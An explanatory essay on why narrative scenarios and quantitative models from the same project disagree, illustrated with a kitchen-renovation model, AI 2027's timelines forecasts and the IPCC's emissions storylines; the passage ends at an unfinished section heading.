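# When narrative scenarios and quantitative models disagree inside one forecasting project

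## Scenarios, projections and forecasts

Governments, companies and research groups often publish both a story about the future and a numerical model of it. The story follows actors through a sequence of events, while the model turns assumptions into quantities and dates. In the late 1990s the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, wrote storylines and had teams of modellers quantify them. The oil company Shell and the American research organisation RAND were using scenarios decades earlier. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, tells a dated story about the arrival of superhuman AI and comes with its own models of when that might happen. The story and the model often disagree. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether each is meant as a scenario, a projection or a forecast, terms that people often confuse.

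### One kitchen, three kinds of statement

A narrative scenario describes in words one way the future could unfold, with events, actors and causes. A projection is a model's calculation of what would happen if stated assumptions held, with no claim that they will hold. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability stated or implied.

A couple about to replace their kitchen could describe the work ahead in three ways. In a narrative scenario, the fitters take down the tiles in the first week and find wiring from the 1960s, rewiring holds everything up for four weeks, the stone worktop then arrives two weeks late, and the couple cook their first proper meal at the end of week twelve. Every delay has a cause, and somebody could have acted differently, since the couple could have called an electrician before the work began. A projection would be that if the fitting takes six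 weeks, the wiring is sound and the worktop arrives on time, the kitchen will be ready at the end of week six. The couple haven't checked the wiring and make no claim about its condition. A forecast would be that there is a 50% chance of a working kitchen by the end of week nine.

These statements go wrong in different ways. The story fails only if it could not have happened or if its parts contradict each other. Kosow and Gaßner (2008), in *Methods of future and scenario analysis*, list plausibility and consistency among the marks of a good scenario, and add that a plausible development need not be a probable one. The projection fails if all its conditions come true and the kitchen still isn't ready. Only the forecast is judged solely by whether the kitchen is ready on the date, and one late kitchen is weak evidence against a forecast of 50%. We need a run of such forecasts to see whether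 about half come true.

Climate researchers distinguish scenarios, projections and forecasts fairly carefully. The IPCC's 2021 *Glossary* defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on a coherent set of assumptions, and adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". It defines a projection as a potential future path of some quantity, often computed with a model, that depends on assumptions that may or may not come true. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Reference sheet of climate adaptation terms* gives the IPCC's corresponding definition of a forecast as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve, usually in probabilities.

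Elsewhere the usage is looser. Kosow and Gaßner found that market researchers and consultants often equate scenarios with forecasts, and that "scenario" can mean either a text or a run of a quantitative model. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006) deliberately stretches the word to cover predictions with sensitivity tests (reruns with altered inputs), while conceding that early scenario writers would have rejected this. The label can also change as numbers pass between teams. The IPCC's *Working Group II* report explains that one group's projected emissions may become the scenario that another group feeds into its model. A publication's label is therefore weak evidence of what its authors are claiming.

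### What a model does with its inputs

A quantitative model has inputs, a structure and outputs. The inputs are numbers that somebody has to supply. The structure is the set of rules, usually equations, that connects them. The outputs are what comes out when a computer (or a patient person) applies the rules to the inputs. For the kitchen, let F be the weeks of fitting, E the weeks lost to the electrics and W the weeks lost waiting for the worktop. The structure is then one line:

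T = F + E + W

T is the number of weeks until the couple can cook. Suppose they give F a 25% chance of being 5, a 50% chance of being 6 and a 25% chance of being 7. They give E an 80% chance of being 0 and a 20% chance of being 4. They give W a 60% chance of being 0, a 30% chance of being 2 and a 10% chance of being 6. A single run with F at 6 and both delays at 0 gives the projection of six weeks.

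A Monte Carlo simulation runs a model many times, with inputs drawn at random from stated ranges, to get a spread of results. In each run, the computer draws values for F, E and W according to their probabilities, adds them up and records the total. After ten thousand runs, the share that end in week six is a good estimate of the model's probability for week six. The kitchen has only eighteen possible combinations, so one can calculate the probabilities exactly. Modellers need random draws when there are dozens of inputs and each can take any value in a range.

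| Finishing week | Share of runs | Finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 12% |
| 6 | 24% | 36% |
| 7 | 18% | 54% |
| 8 | 12% | 66% |
| 9 | 9% | 75% |
| 10 | 6% | 81% |
| 11 | 6.5% | 87.5% |
| 12 | 7% | 94.5% |
| 13 | 3.5% | 98% |
| 15 to 17 | 2% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely date, which here is week 6. The median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Here it is week 7, because 36% of runs have finished by week 6 and 54% by week 7. The mean is the average over all runs, which is 8 weeks (6 for fitting, 0.8 for the electrics and 1.2 for the worktop).

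An 80% interval usually runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th. A percentile is a value that a given percentage of the results do not exceed, and the median is the 50th. Of 1,000 runs, the 800 left after dropping the fastest 100 and the slowest 100 range from week 5 to week 12.

The mode, median and mean differ because good luck can shorten the job by one week, while bad luck can lengthen it by eleven. Models of when a technology will arrive tend to be skewed in the same direction, since a project can overrun by far more than it can finish early. In a few runs of such a model, the event may never happen. The mean date is then not finite, but the median still is if the event happens in more than half of the runs.

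The interval covers only the uncertainty that the couple put in. Their equation adds the two delays together, but perhaps they can wait for the electrician and the worktop at the same time, so that only the longer delay counts. In that case the mode and median stay the same, but the worst case drops from week 17 to week 13. More random draws from the first version would not have shown this. The IPCC similarly warns that the spread of results across climate models may not capture all the uncertainty, even when it is expressed as a number.

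The couple, who have hired this firm before, give their own forecast as a 50% chance by week nine, two weeks later than their model's median. A forecaster who adjusts a model's output by judgement and stands by the result is giving an all-things-considered forecast, which can differ from the model's median without either being a mistake.

### Why one project publishes both

Much of what decides the future can't be entered into a quantitative model. *Scenarios*, part of the IPCC's 2001 assessment, argues that narrative lets writers include sudden shifts, surprises, values and institutions, though the result may look arbitrary and weakly supported. Model-based work is systematic, and other people can repeat it.

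In *Global Scenarios in Historical Perspective*, Raskin, Monks and colleagues (2005) argue that a model alone is not enough over long periods. They consider quantitative forecasting legitimate only to the extent that analysts can describe the present state well, know the forces driving change, and count on those forces to persist. None of these conditions holds for whole societies over decades, because scientific knowledge is incomplete, complex systems behave unexpectedly, and the outcome depends on choices people have not yet made. This is a reason to distrust long-range probabilities, but one can accept it and still want a model, because scenario writers can't foresee those choices any better than modelers can.

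The story shows sequence and choice well. E, which is a number between 0 and 4 in the kitchen model, becomes a moment in the story when the fitters stop work, and a reader sees at once that a phone call beforehand would have helped. Stories can also help the people who build the model. In the IPCC's *Narrative Storylines and Scenario Quantifications*, the emissions team said it wrote storylines because they helped the team think coherently about how the driving forces interact and made the scenarios easier to explain to users. According to the IPCC, storylines also kept the scenarios from becoming an arbitrary combination of numbers.

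Modelling imposes discipline because the modeller has to write down a figure that others can dispute, whereas a storyteller can leave a delay vague or let the electrician come quickly to suit the plot. The model is also easy to rerun. If an inspection shows that the wiring is sound, the couple set E to 0 and the mean falls from 8 weeks to 7.2. They would have to rewrite a story to make the same change.

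Narrative scenarios and quantitative models are hardest to reconcile on probability. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report of the U.S. Climate Change Science Program, points out that analysts can readily attach subjective probabilities to ranges of one or two quantities. Doing so for rich narratives is much harder, because they have no clear boundaries and there is no defined interval "between" one story and the next. In the kitchen example, the exact delays in the couple's story (six weeks of fitting, four for rewiring, two for the worktop) occur in 3% of runs. But the story as a whole has no probability until someone decides whether it would still be the same story if the worktop were three weeks late, or if the fitters found damp instead of old wiring.

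The difference between exploratory and normative scenarios matters to anyone taking dates from a scenario. Exploratory scenarios describe what could happen, starting from the present and following causes forward. Normative scenarios describe what should happen, or how to reach a desired future, and their writers often work backwards from it. A couple planning a birthday dinner in week eight write a normative scenario when they list what they must order and by when. Climate analysts do the same when they set a limit for carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and look for energy systems that would stay within it.

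Week eight in the dinner plan is a target, not an expectation. Kosow and Gaßner observe that exploratory scenarios sometimes include probability estimates but normative ones seldom do, because normative scenarios rest on the assumption that action can change the odds. They also doubt that the two types can be cleanly separated, since choosing which factors matter already involves values. Still, a reader can usually tell what question a scenario was meant to answer, and it is worth working that out before comparing the scenario with any model.

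### Where the method came from

The American strategist Herman Kahn began telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons as a young defence analyst at RAND in the late 1940s, according to the magazine *strategy+business*. *On Thermonuclear War* made him known to the public in 1960. By the time *Thinking About the Unthinkable* appeared in 1962, he had left RAND to co-found the Hudson Institute, according to INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND*. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener defined scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events used to focus attention on "causal processes and decision points", a definition that does not require the events to be likely.

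Shell took up the idea for business. Harvard Business Review (2013) traces Shell's work to two planners, Ted Newland and Jimmy Davidson, who became the company's first overall head of planning in 1967. Newland and a colleague, Henk Alkema, developed long-term outlooks as alternative futures and sent the first oil-price scenarios to senior executives by mid-1971. Around then Davidson brought in Pierre Wack, who became one of the founders of the Shell method. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) repeats Wack's complaint that forecasts tend to be wrong when managers need them most. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will be much like today, so they miss the large shifts that make whole strategies obsolete.

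Computer models of the world's future developed separately from narrative scenarios. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) linked population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution in one model and ran it from 1900 to 2100 under fourteen sets of assumptions. Kahn and his colleagues replied in 1976 with an optimistic narrative, *The Next 200 Years*. Raskin and colleagues describe the whole literature up to 1995 as two streams, one narrative and one quantitative, that hardly overlapped.

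Environmental researchers then combined narratives with numbers, at first tentatively. A workshop in the 1980s produced four "surprise-rich" futures in words, and a companion publication in 1989 sketched them in numbers. From 1995 the Global Scenario Group, convened by the Stockholm Environment Institute, quantified its narratives with a software tool called PoleStar. In 2000 the IPCC published storylines that six modelling groups had quantified.

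The procedure became known as story-and-simulation. Its known weak point is that modellers have to estimate their inputs by interpreting the text, which the IPCC's *Storylines* (2007) acknowledges is often subjective.

A story and a model remain different kinds of claim even when they are published together. The couple's story ends with the kitchen finished in week twelve. Their model's runs most often end in week six, with a median of week seven, and their own forecast gives even odds of finishing by week nine. They could defend all four figures, but a friend who has heard only the story will expect a kitchen in week twelve. When the story and the model in one project differ, what may a reader conclude from each?

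## How a story and a model from the same team come to differ

A story and a model from the same team can differ for at least eight reasons, most of which are not mistakes. Sometimes the team has reported different numbers from the same calculation, which is harmless once readers know it. Sometimes the team made a defensible choice, such as following one colleague's opinion. The difference is an error when someone presents one kind of number as another, or claims that a model supports something nobody calculated.

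### One curve, several dates

Suppose a team models how long the world will wait, from April 2025, for some new technology. The result is a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve on which waiting more than twice the median time is exactly as likely as waiting less than half of it. Two numbers fix the curve: the median m and a measure of spread, sigma (σ). Let m be 5 years and σ be 0.9, which puts about two-thirds of the outcomes between 2 and 12 years. Then:

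mode = m × e^(−σ²) = 5 × e^(−0.81) ≈ 2.2 years

mean = m × e^(σ²/2) = 5 × e^(0.405) ≈ 7.5 years

Counting from April 2025, the mode falls in mid-2027, the median in early 2030 and the mean in late 2032. The chance of arrival before 2028 is about 25%. Two colleagues who agree completely on this forecast may still give different dates, with one setting a story in 2027 because it is the most likely year and the other reporting a median of 2030.

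Readers can still mistake 2027 for the date the team expects. It is the most likely year on this curve, at about 13%, but 2028 has about a 12% chance, so a small change to the inputs could put 2028 ahead. About 82% of the outcomes fall after 2027.

That last figure helps reconcile two descriptions of *AI 2027*, a story set earlier than its authors' median dates. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, one of the main authors, says the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years or close to it. His co-author Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, called the story "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about 80% of possible outcomes would be slower. Both descriptions can hold, because on the invented curve the most likely date and the 80th-percentile-fast date are less than two months apart.

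This cause is harmless if the team names the statistic, but teams often don't. Lifland told AXRP that, on timelines, "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode". His organisation, the AI Futures Project, admits in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that it had not reported its old medians prominently. It wrote the post partly because newspapers had compared its old mode with a third statistic, a new model's output at median inputs.

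### Median inputs do not give a median result

The quickest way to get a single date from a model is to run it once with every input set to its median. The AI Futures Project lists this date separately from the median of its Monte Carlo simulations and notes that the two sometimes differ significantly.

An example with two independent tasks shows why. A product is ready only when both tasks are finished, people work on them at the same time, and each has a lognormal duration with a median of 2 years and a σ of 1. A single run at median inputs gives 2 years. But each task has only a 50% chance of being done by then, so the chance that both are done is 25%. For that chance to reach 50%, each task must have a √0.5, or about 71%, chance of being done. This happens at 2 × e^0.545, or about 3.4 years, which is the simulated median.

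If the two tasks must be done one after the other, adding their median durations gives 4 years, but the simulated median is nearly 5 because both durations are skewed towards delay. If either task alone is enough, as with two rival routes to the same invention, the simulated median is only about 1.2 years, which is shorter than the median inputs suggest.

A project that depends on several parallel tasks is more likely to finish late than any one of them, which schedulers call merge bias. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the example of two tests that each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is 36%, and a third such test cuts it to 22%. On one Coast Guard ship, 57 activities fed into a single delivery milestone. GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates* applies a simulation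 to part of a house-building schedule. The ordinary schedule ends on 10 February, but the simulation's expected date is 25 February, with only about a 7% chance of finishing by the 10th. A contractor who wanted 70% certainty would have to promise 2 March.

Running a model with its inputs set to their medians gives a good projection, but it is an error to call the resulting date "the median". If a writer uses that date in a story, the events may happen earlier than the team itself estimates, even though nobody meant the story to be optimistic.

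### Too much detail, too few shocks

Every event a writer adds to a story makes the whole story less likely, although psychologists have found that detail can make a story more believable. If a plot has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the chance of the whole plot is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Even at 95% a step, it is only about 60%.

Writers of detailed scenarios knowingly accept a lower chance of being right. Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a specific hypothesis has value even when it is improbable. *AI 2027* had to specify what goals the AIs would end up with. It uses the version its writers thought most likely, and Lifland recalled giving that version perhaps 10% or 20%. Saying that a detailed story probably won't happen exactly as written is therefore a weak objection. A better critique would examine which steps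 the conclusion depends on and how likely those are.

The error is to apply a broad claim's probability to a narrower one. In the lognormal example, 25% is the probability that the technology arrives before 2028. A ten-step plot describes only one way for that to happen. If the plot has an 11% chance given arrival before 2028, a figure that refining the arrival model would not change, its overall probability is about 3%.

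Stories can also contain too few shocks. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. In any one month the most likely outcome is that nothing does, so a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will describe three years without a shock. But the chance of at least one shock in three years is about 67% (1 − 0.97^36). Lifland thinks the team should probably have put more such events into *AI 2027*, though he also saw that any particular shock is improbable and easy for critics to attack.

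Durations have the same problem. In the two-task example, the likeliest duration for each task is 2 × e^(−1) years, about nine months. A story that gives each task its likeliest duration, one after the other, would look reasonable chapter by chapter and have the product ready in a year and a half. The simulated median for the same two tasks is nearly five years.

In *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener list events since 1900, including two world wars, the Great Depression and the rise of fascism, and judge that nobody speculating in 1900 or 1933 would have predicted most of them. Their own outline of the years to 2000 is nevertheless "surprise-free". They exclude invasion, revolution, famine and depression in the established nations, among much else. They concede that a real 33-year period without many political and technological surprises would be very surprising,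 and they offer the outline to sceptics chiefly as a norm for comparison and disagreement.

A smooth story is a sensible choice when used like that. It misleads readers if the writer presents it as the typical course of events, because a simulation that includes the shocks will usually give a different date, and a later one if most shocks cause delay.

### What the model leaves out

Modellers often exclude shocks on purpose. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the model published with *AI 2027*, estimates when an AI company will first have a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding work of the company's best engineers far faster and cheaper. Lifland and Jurkovic assume no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves, and no serious disruption of supplies. Yet one of the two endings of *AI 2027* depends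 on a committee's decision to slow the leading company down. The story and the model are compatible because the committee votes after the superhuman coder has arrived, and the model forecasts only that arrival.

Conditions like these change what a probability means. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2030 if nothing disrupts progress, and the team sees a 30% chance of a disruption that would push arrival beyond 2030. The team's unconditional probability is then 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. The 50% can't be compared directly with a story that includes a war, because it assumes no disruption.

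Leaving out disruptions is usually reasonable, since a modeller of software progress has no special insight into wars, but a team can lose track of what its forecasts assume. *Timelines Forecast* excludes government slowdowns at the top of the page, yet FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to it, gives government intervention as one reason for its later dates. In August 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledged that the team's documents had implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns, while some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. Since then the forecasts have been conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. The earlier inconsistency was an honest error, but an error nonetheless, because nobody outside the team could have known which question a given forecaster had answered.

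In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's next story, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team calls the story a recommendation, not a prediction, which makes it a normative scenario. The delay comes from a policy that the team's forecasts now exclude by design, and that exclusion can create a ten-year gap between story and forecast.

Some of a story's claims have no counterpart in the model. In *AI 2027*, China steals the leading company's AI and somebody leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. The timelines model has inputs such as the length of tasks that AIs can complete and how fast that length is growing, but none for spies or leaks, so its output is not evidence for or against those events.

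*Linking a storyline with multiple models* (Trutnevyte, Barton and colleagues, 2014) translated Central Co-ordination, a detailed storyline of the British power system up to 2050, into a common set of targets for six power system models, and also applied two appraisal techniques. The storyline remained useful for describing governance and the choices of the main actors, but many of its numerical targets were inconsistent with the modelling results. It overestimated how far demand would fall and how much wave and tidal power the country would build, and it underestimated the need for back-up capacity and the role of nuclear power.

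Trutnevyte and colleagues found these faults because they tested the numerical claims against models whose results could contradict them. The claims about governance were never tested this way. A model can harmlessly omit governance, but a team that calls its whole story "model-based" because a model supports the numbers is making an error that readers will find hard to detect.

### Which draft, and whose opinion

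A story can also differ from a model because some forecasts arrive too late to change the plot easily. Lifland told AXRP that the estimates of computing power for *AI 2027* were ready early, went straight into the story, and were easy to adjust afterwards. The forecasts of when superhuman AI would arrive, and of how fast progress would then accelerate, came later. Moving the plot by a year or two would have meant a great deal of rewriting, so the team changed little. The later forecasts did influence the spacing between milestones, but Lifland describes them as otherwise mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning. The story's main date therefore did not come from the published model, although its computing figures did come from a forecast and the finished text looks equally well supported throughout.

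A late model run matters more the further it moves the result. If the final version of the invented lognormal model has a median of 8 years instead of 5, with the same σ, the most likely date shifts from mid-2027 to late 2028, and the chance of arrival before 2028 falls from 25% to about 12%. The 2027 story is still possible, and a team short of time could reasonably keep it with a note about the change, but the team would be wrong to still describe 2027 as the most likely year.

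Colleagues also disagree. Lifland and Jurkovic published their individual all-things-considered forecasts alongside one from a group of three FutureSearch forecasters, and the medians span five years. The story instead started from the view of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose median when writing began was close to the date in the plot.

A team could split the difference, but a compromise works better for a number than for a plot. If one author expects an event in 2027 because progress is accelerating, and another expects it in 2035 because progress will stall first, a story set in 2031 may describe a world that neither believes in. Basing the story on one person's view keeps its causes coherent, but readers tend to attribute the result to everyone on the title page or to the wrong person. When the AI Futures Project put its later model online, the date it displayed came from Lifland's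 inputs. Despite an explanation on the page, several newspapers reported the date as Kokotajlo's view. The team then changed the default to Kokotajlo's inputs.

### Adjusting the model by judgement

Forecasters commonly change a model's output before they publish it. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, describes this as the most frequent form of judgemental forecasting in practice. Typically, a company planner receives a statistical estimate of next month's sales and raises or lowers it to account for something the data don't contain, such as a promotion or a competitor's plans.

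The evidence that such adjustments help is fairly good for sales. In four large supply-chain companies covered by the review, downward adjustments improved accuracy more than upward ones, and large adjustments more than small ones. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) summarises a series of studies at a British healthcare company, where managers' adjustments made forecasts more accurate overall but also more optimistic. Small upward adjustments tended to make forecasts worse, presumably because managers need a definite reason to make a large change but may make a small increase out of little more than hope.

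These findings apply only weakly to forecasts of a new technology. A sales planner makes adjustments every month and soon learns whether each one was right, while someone forecasting the arrival of superhuman AI gets almost no such practice. The argument that forecasters should allow for something they know is missing from the model still applies.

Lifland's adjustments to his own models are unusually well documented. In 2025 he put his median date for the superhuman coder over a year later than the model's, because he gave some weight to the model being confused, badly framed or incomplete. He now thinks the later date looks more accurate. According to the AI Futures Project, he adjusted the successor model's forecasts in both directions in January 2026. He placed the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for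 coding, about a year and a half later than the model did. But he placed AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks about a year and a half earlier, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

His colleagues start from the same model and adjust it differently. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo takes the date the model gives for the Automated Coder with his own inputs, moves it one month earlier and is slightly more confident in it. Another member of the team finds the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 too confident and lowers it to 60%. These are legitimate adjustments, but if one of their dates later appeared in a story, a reader who ran the model could not reproduce it.

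*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) lists bias, overreaction and undocumented interventions as the known risks of manual adjustment. Undocumented interventions matter most for a project that also publishes a story, because outsiders can't tell whether a date came from the model, a manual adjustment or the plot.

Central banks have the same trouble, even with far more staff and data. After a period of unprecedented economic shocks, Bernanke's *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024) reviewed how the Bank makes and uses its forecasts. In its response, the Bank acknowledged that it had struggled to balance model results and human judgement within one central projection. The recommendations reproduced in Climate Econometrics' *The Bernanke Review Overview and Data* include regularly scrutinising any variable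 whose forecast consistently depends more on outside judgement than on the model, and regularly publishing alternative scenarios beside the central forecast.

Each of the eight causes leaves its own symptom, and the authors could usually settle the matter with a sentence or two.

| Cause | Symptom | Disclosure that would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Different statistics | The story's date is earlier than the median but near the peak of the model's curve | Mode, median and interval for the same milestone, and which one the story follows |
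| A run at median inputs | One model yields two "median" dates | A label on each figure, with the simulated median beside it |
| Detail and smoothness | Each step looks plausible, but few simulated runs resemble the whole | Which steps the authors think likely, which are illustrations, and which shocks they left out |
| The model's assumptions | The story contains a war, law or slowdown that the model excludes | The conditions, stated next to each headline number |
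| No variable for the claim | Nothing in the model's output corresponds to the event | A list of the story's claims that rest on judgement alone |
| Story drafted first | The story's date matches an older version of the model or an older opinion | The date of the draft and the version of the model |
| Authors disagree | The story matches one author's forecast and not the others' | Each author's forecast, and whose view the story follows |
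| Judgemental adjustment | The published forecast differs from the model's output | Both figures, with the reason for the difference |

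## Story first: the IPCC's storylines and the tests of their consistency

A team that writes its story first and takes its model's inputs from that story should have fewer disagreements between the two to explain. Environmental researchers have worked this way since the 1990s. Their later tests of some of these stories suggest that the method links story and model less closely than one might expect.

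### From words to inputs and back

Alcamo's *Scenarios as tools for international environmental assessments* (2001) sets out story-and-simulation in ten steps. A scenario team organises the project and a scenario panel writes the stories. Once the two groups have agreed on goals and an outline, the panel drafts storylines. The team turns each draft into numbers for driving forces such as population and income. Modelling teams run their models on those numbers to calculate results such as emissions or water use. They report to the panel, which revises the storylines in light of the results. The groups repeat the quantifying, modelling and revising until they have a draft they can accept. Outside reviewers then comment, the team and panel revise again, and the project publishes the story and the numbers together. Alcamo's example timetable takes three years.

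Turning words into numbers is the hard part. Alcamo reprints an excerpt from the IPCC's A1 storyline, about a rich and fast-growing world, which already includes some figures. Population reaches about nine billion in 2050 and falls to about seven billion by 2100, the world economy grows by about 3% a year, and the energy used per unit of output falls by 1.3% a year. From the last two figures, a modeller can work out that over a century the economy grows about nineteenfold (1.03^100) and energy use about fivefold ((1.03 × 0.987)^100).

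Other parts of the excerpt contain no figures. In the storyline, people eat more meat and dairy products at first, then perhaps less as an ageing society worries about its health. They own many cars and live in sprawling suburbs. A model of farmland requires figures for meat consumption by region and decade, so somebody has to choose them, and two careful readers of the same storyline could choose differently.

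The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, an international study of the world's ecosystems, used a longer version of the procedure. *Methodology for Developing the MA Scenarios* (Alcamo, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2005) describes its fourteen steps. The organisers interviewed likely users before anyone wrote a storyline, and the plan included two revisions of the stories. After the second revision, the modellers updated their inputs and ran the models again before the draft went out for review. This order guards against the problem *AI 2027* had when its timelines forecast arrived after the plot was largely fixed. It also takes a lot of resources, and energy researchers who use story-and-simulation often recommend repeated rounds without carrying them out.

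The method nevertheless spread quickly. The IPCC (2007) reviewed later global scenario exercises and found that all had adopted it. Many had made assumptions similar to those in the IPCC's scenarios, and some had used the same models. Agreement among these exercises is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent ones.

### Four storylines, six models, forty runs

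The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) was the first landmark use of the method. It explores how greenhouse gas emissions might develop up to 2100 if governments took no additional climate initiatives. According to the IPCC's *Narrative Scenarios and Storylines*, the report's team broadly agreed that there could be no "best guess" scenario. The team settled on four storylines because an even number has no middle case for readers to mistake for the most likely one. Two would have been too few to show how many different forces shape the future, and the team thought that more than four would complicate the process.

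The storylines differ in whether the world is more globalised or more regional, and in whether it emphasises economic development or the environment. Six modelling teams, two each from Japan and the United States and one each from the Netherlands and Austria, then produced 40 quantified scenarios. The IPCC calls the scenarios based on one storyline a family.

| Family | World in the storyline | Runs | Runs sharing global population and GDP | Model behind the marker |
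|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Very rapid growth, low population growth, regions converge | 17 | 13 | AIM (Japan) |
| A2 | Self-reliant regions, high population growth, slower technology | 6 | 2 | ASF (United States) |
| B1 | Same population as A1, service economy, clean technology, global solutions | 9 | 7 | IMAGE (Netherlands) |
| B2 | Local solutions, moderate population growth, intermediate development | 8 | 4 | MESSAGE (Austria) |

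The limits of the models shaped the stories even before the modellers quantified them. The team left out surprises, and also disaster scenarios that would be hard to quantify with formal models. Because the writers left disasters out partly for convenience, readers cannot infer from the omission how likely the writers thought disasters were.

A1 has more runs than the others because the team split it into groups with different energy systems, from heavy use of coal to rapid decarbonisation. According to the IPCC, varying the energy system alone produced a range of emissions almost as wide as all the other main driving forces together. Emissions in the fossil-fuel versions of A1 approach those of the A2 family, while emissions in the version with the most advanced technology approach those of B1. The A1 storyline therefore gives a good deal of information about incomes and family size but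 very little about emissions unless the energy system is also specified.

Users asked for fewer scenarios, so the team chose one run from each family as its "marker". It considered which early runs reflected the story best, the preferences of some modelling teams, the spread of emissions across all four markers, and the need to use four different models. The markers are not the average runs of their families, and the IPCC describes them as "first among equals", but they received far more scrutiny than the other runs. Modellers usually tried to reproduce each marker with at least four different models, and there was no time or money to do this for all 40 runs.

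The team posted preliminary versions of the markers on its website in 1998, partly so that climate modellers could start using them for the IPCC's next assessment. It then refined them without changing their population and GDP or the rough size of their emissions. The emissions in a climate model run based on the 1998 version are therefore similar, but not necessarily identical, to those of the marker in the 2000 report, and readers can learn this only from the report's account of its own history.

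### Tolerances and labels

The storylines came with recommended population and GDP paths, and the six teams agreed how closely a run had to follow its family's marker to count as harmonised. From 1990 to 2100, the run's global population had to stay within 5% of the marker's and its global GDP within 10%, though a miss in one ten-year period did not disqualify it.

The stricter standard, "fully harmonised", added tests for the IPCC's four world regions and for final energy use, the energy that reaches consumers. Regional population could differ by up to 10% and GDP by up to 25%. Global final energy had to stay within 15%, and the regional tolerance for energy tightened from 25% before 2020 to 15% after 2050.

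Of the 40 runs, 26 met the global standard for population and GDP, but only 11 met the full standard. The IPCC's *Scenario Quantification and Overview* gives the reasons. The models divided the world into different regions, so the teams had to run them repeatedly and adjust the inputs until the regional totals matched. Some models calculated GDP from other variables rather than taking it as an input, so modellers could match the agreed figure only by working backwards. Some teams also chose different paths on purpose. The IPCC did not want every run harmonised, because agreeing on inputs "somewhat artificially compresses uncertainty".

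Of the 14 runs that did not meet the standard, three missed it only slightly. One run, A2-A1-MiniCAM, was designed to explore a different reading of the A2 storyline. It and two other MiniCAM runs arrived after the deadline of 15 July 1999 and describe futures quite unlike those of their families. The Dutch team's A2 and B2 runs came from preliminary experiments in March 1998 that it lacked the resources to repeat, and the IPCC states that the team can provide no background data for them.

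The labels are the most useful part of the whole exercise for anyone comparing a story with numbers. Each run's name identifies its storyline and its model, so A2-ASF is the A2 storyline in the ASF model. An overview table sorts the runs into "harmonised" and "other", and a reader can use the sorting to find out where a difference in emissions came from:

| Runs compared within one family | What they share | What a difference in emissions reflects |
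|---|---|---|
| Fully harmonised | Population, GDP and final energy, globally and by region | The models' internal assumptions, such as technology, diets and crop yields |
| Globally harmonised | Global population and GDP | The same, plus different regional assumptions and energy use |
| Other | The storyline only | The same, plus a different reading of the story |

If two fully harmonised runs give different emissions, the difference comes from the models, and rewriting the storyline would not remove it. If emissions differ only among the "other" runs, the storyline may be too vague to determine them.

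The overview table marks 17 runs with an asterisk as fully harmonised, but the number given in the IPCC's text is 11, or 13 with two runs that were exempt from the energy test. According to the more detailed table in the same chapter, the other four (A1C-MESSAGE, A1G-MESSAGE, B2-MARIA and B2C-MARIA) meet the standard for the world as a whole but not for every region. The mislabelling does little harm because the report also prints the criteria and each run's status, so an outsider can find the error.

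### Forty runs and no probabilities

The IPCC did not treat any storyline, or any run within a family, as more probable than another. Its *Emissions Scenarios* advises users to work with at least the four markers and never to single out one scenario for any purpose.

Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected to the scenarios' lack of probabilities in *Nature* in 2001. He argued that policymakers have to consider both how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is, and that if the experts who built the scenarios won't estimate the odds, users who know less will make up their own.

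The IPCC's own numbers show how easily that could happen. Treating all 40 runs as equally likely gives the A1 world a probability of 17 in 40, or about 43%. Treating the four families as equally likely gives it 25%. The teams' technical chapters sort the runs into seven groups, four of them in A1, so treating the groups as equally likely gives 57%. Governments merged two of the A1 groups when they approved the summary for policymakers, which lowers A1's share to 50%. These figures depend on how many runs the teams had time to make and how the IPCC sorted them, not on anyone's opinion about the future.

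Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, two of the report's authors, replied in the same journal. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments and measured frequencies, which cannot be obtained for the twenty-first century. They added that population, income, technology and politics depend on one another, so one cannot assign each a separate probability and multiply them. They feared that assigning probabilities would replace uncertainty with spurious expert opinion.

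This reply is more convincing about storylines, which have no clear boundaries, than about single numbers. Experts can give an 80% interval for emissions in 2100, say that it is their own judgement, and leave the storylines unranked. The reply also doesn't answer Schneider's point that users would invent their own odds. It gives reasons to distrust probabilities, but no reason to think that readers will do without them.

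### A dispute over exchange rates

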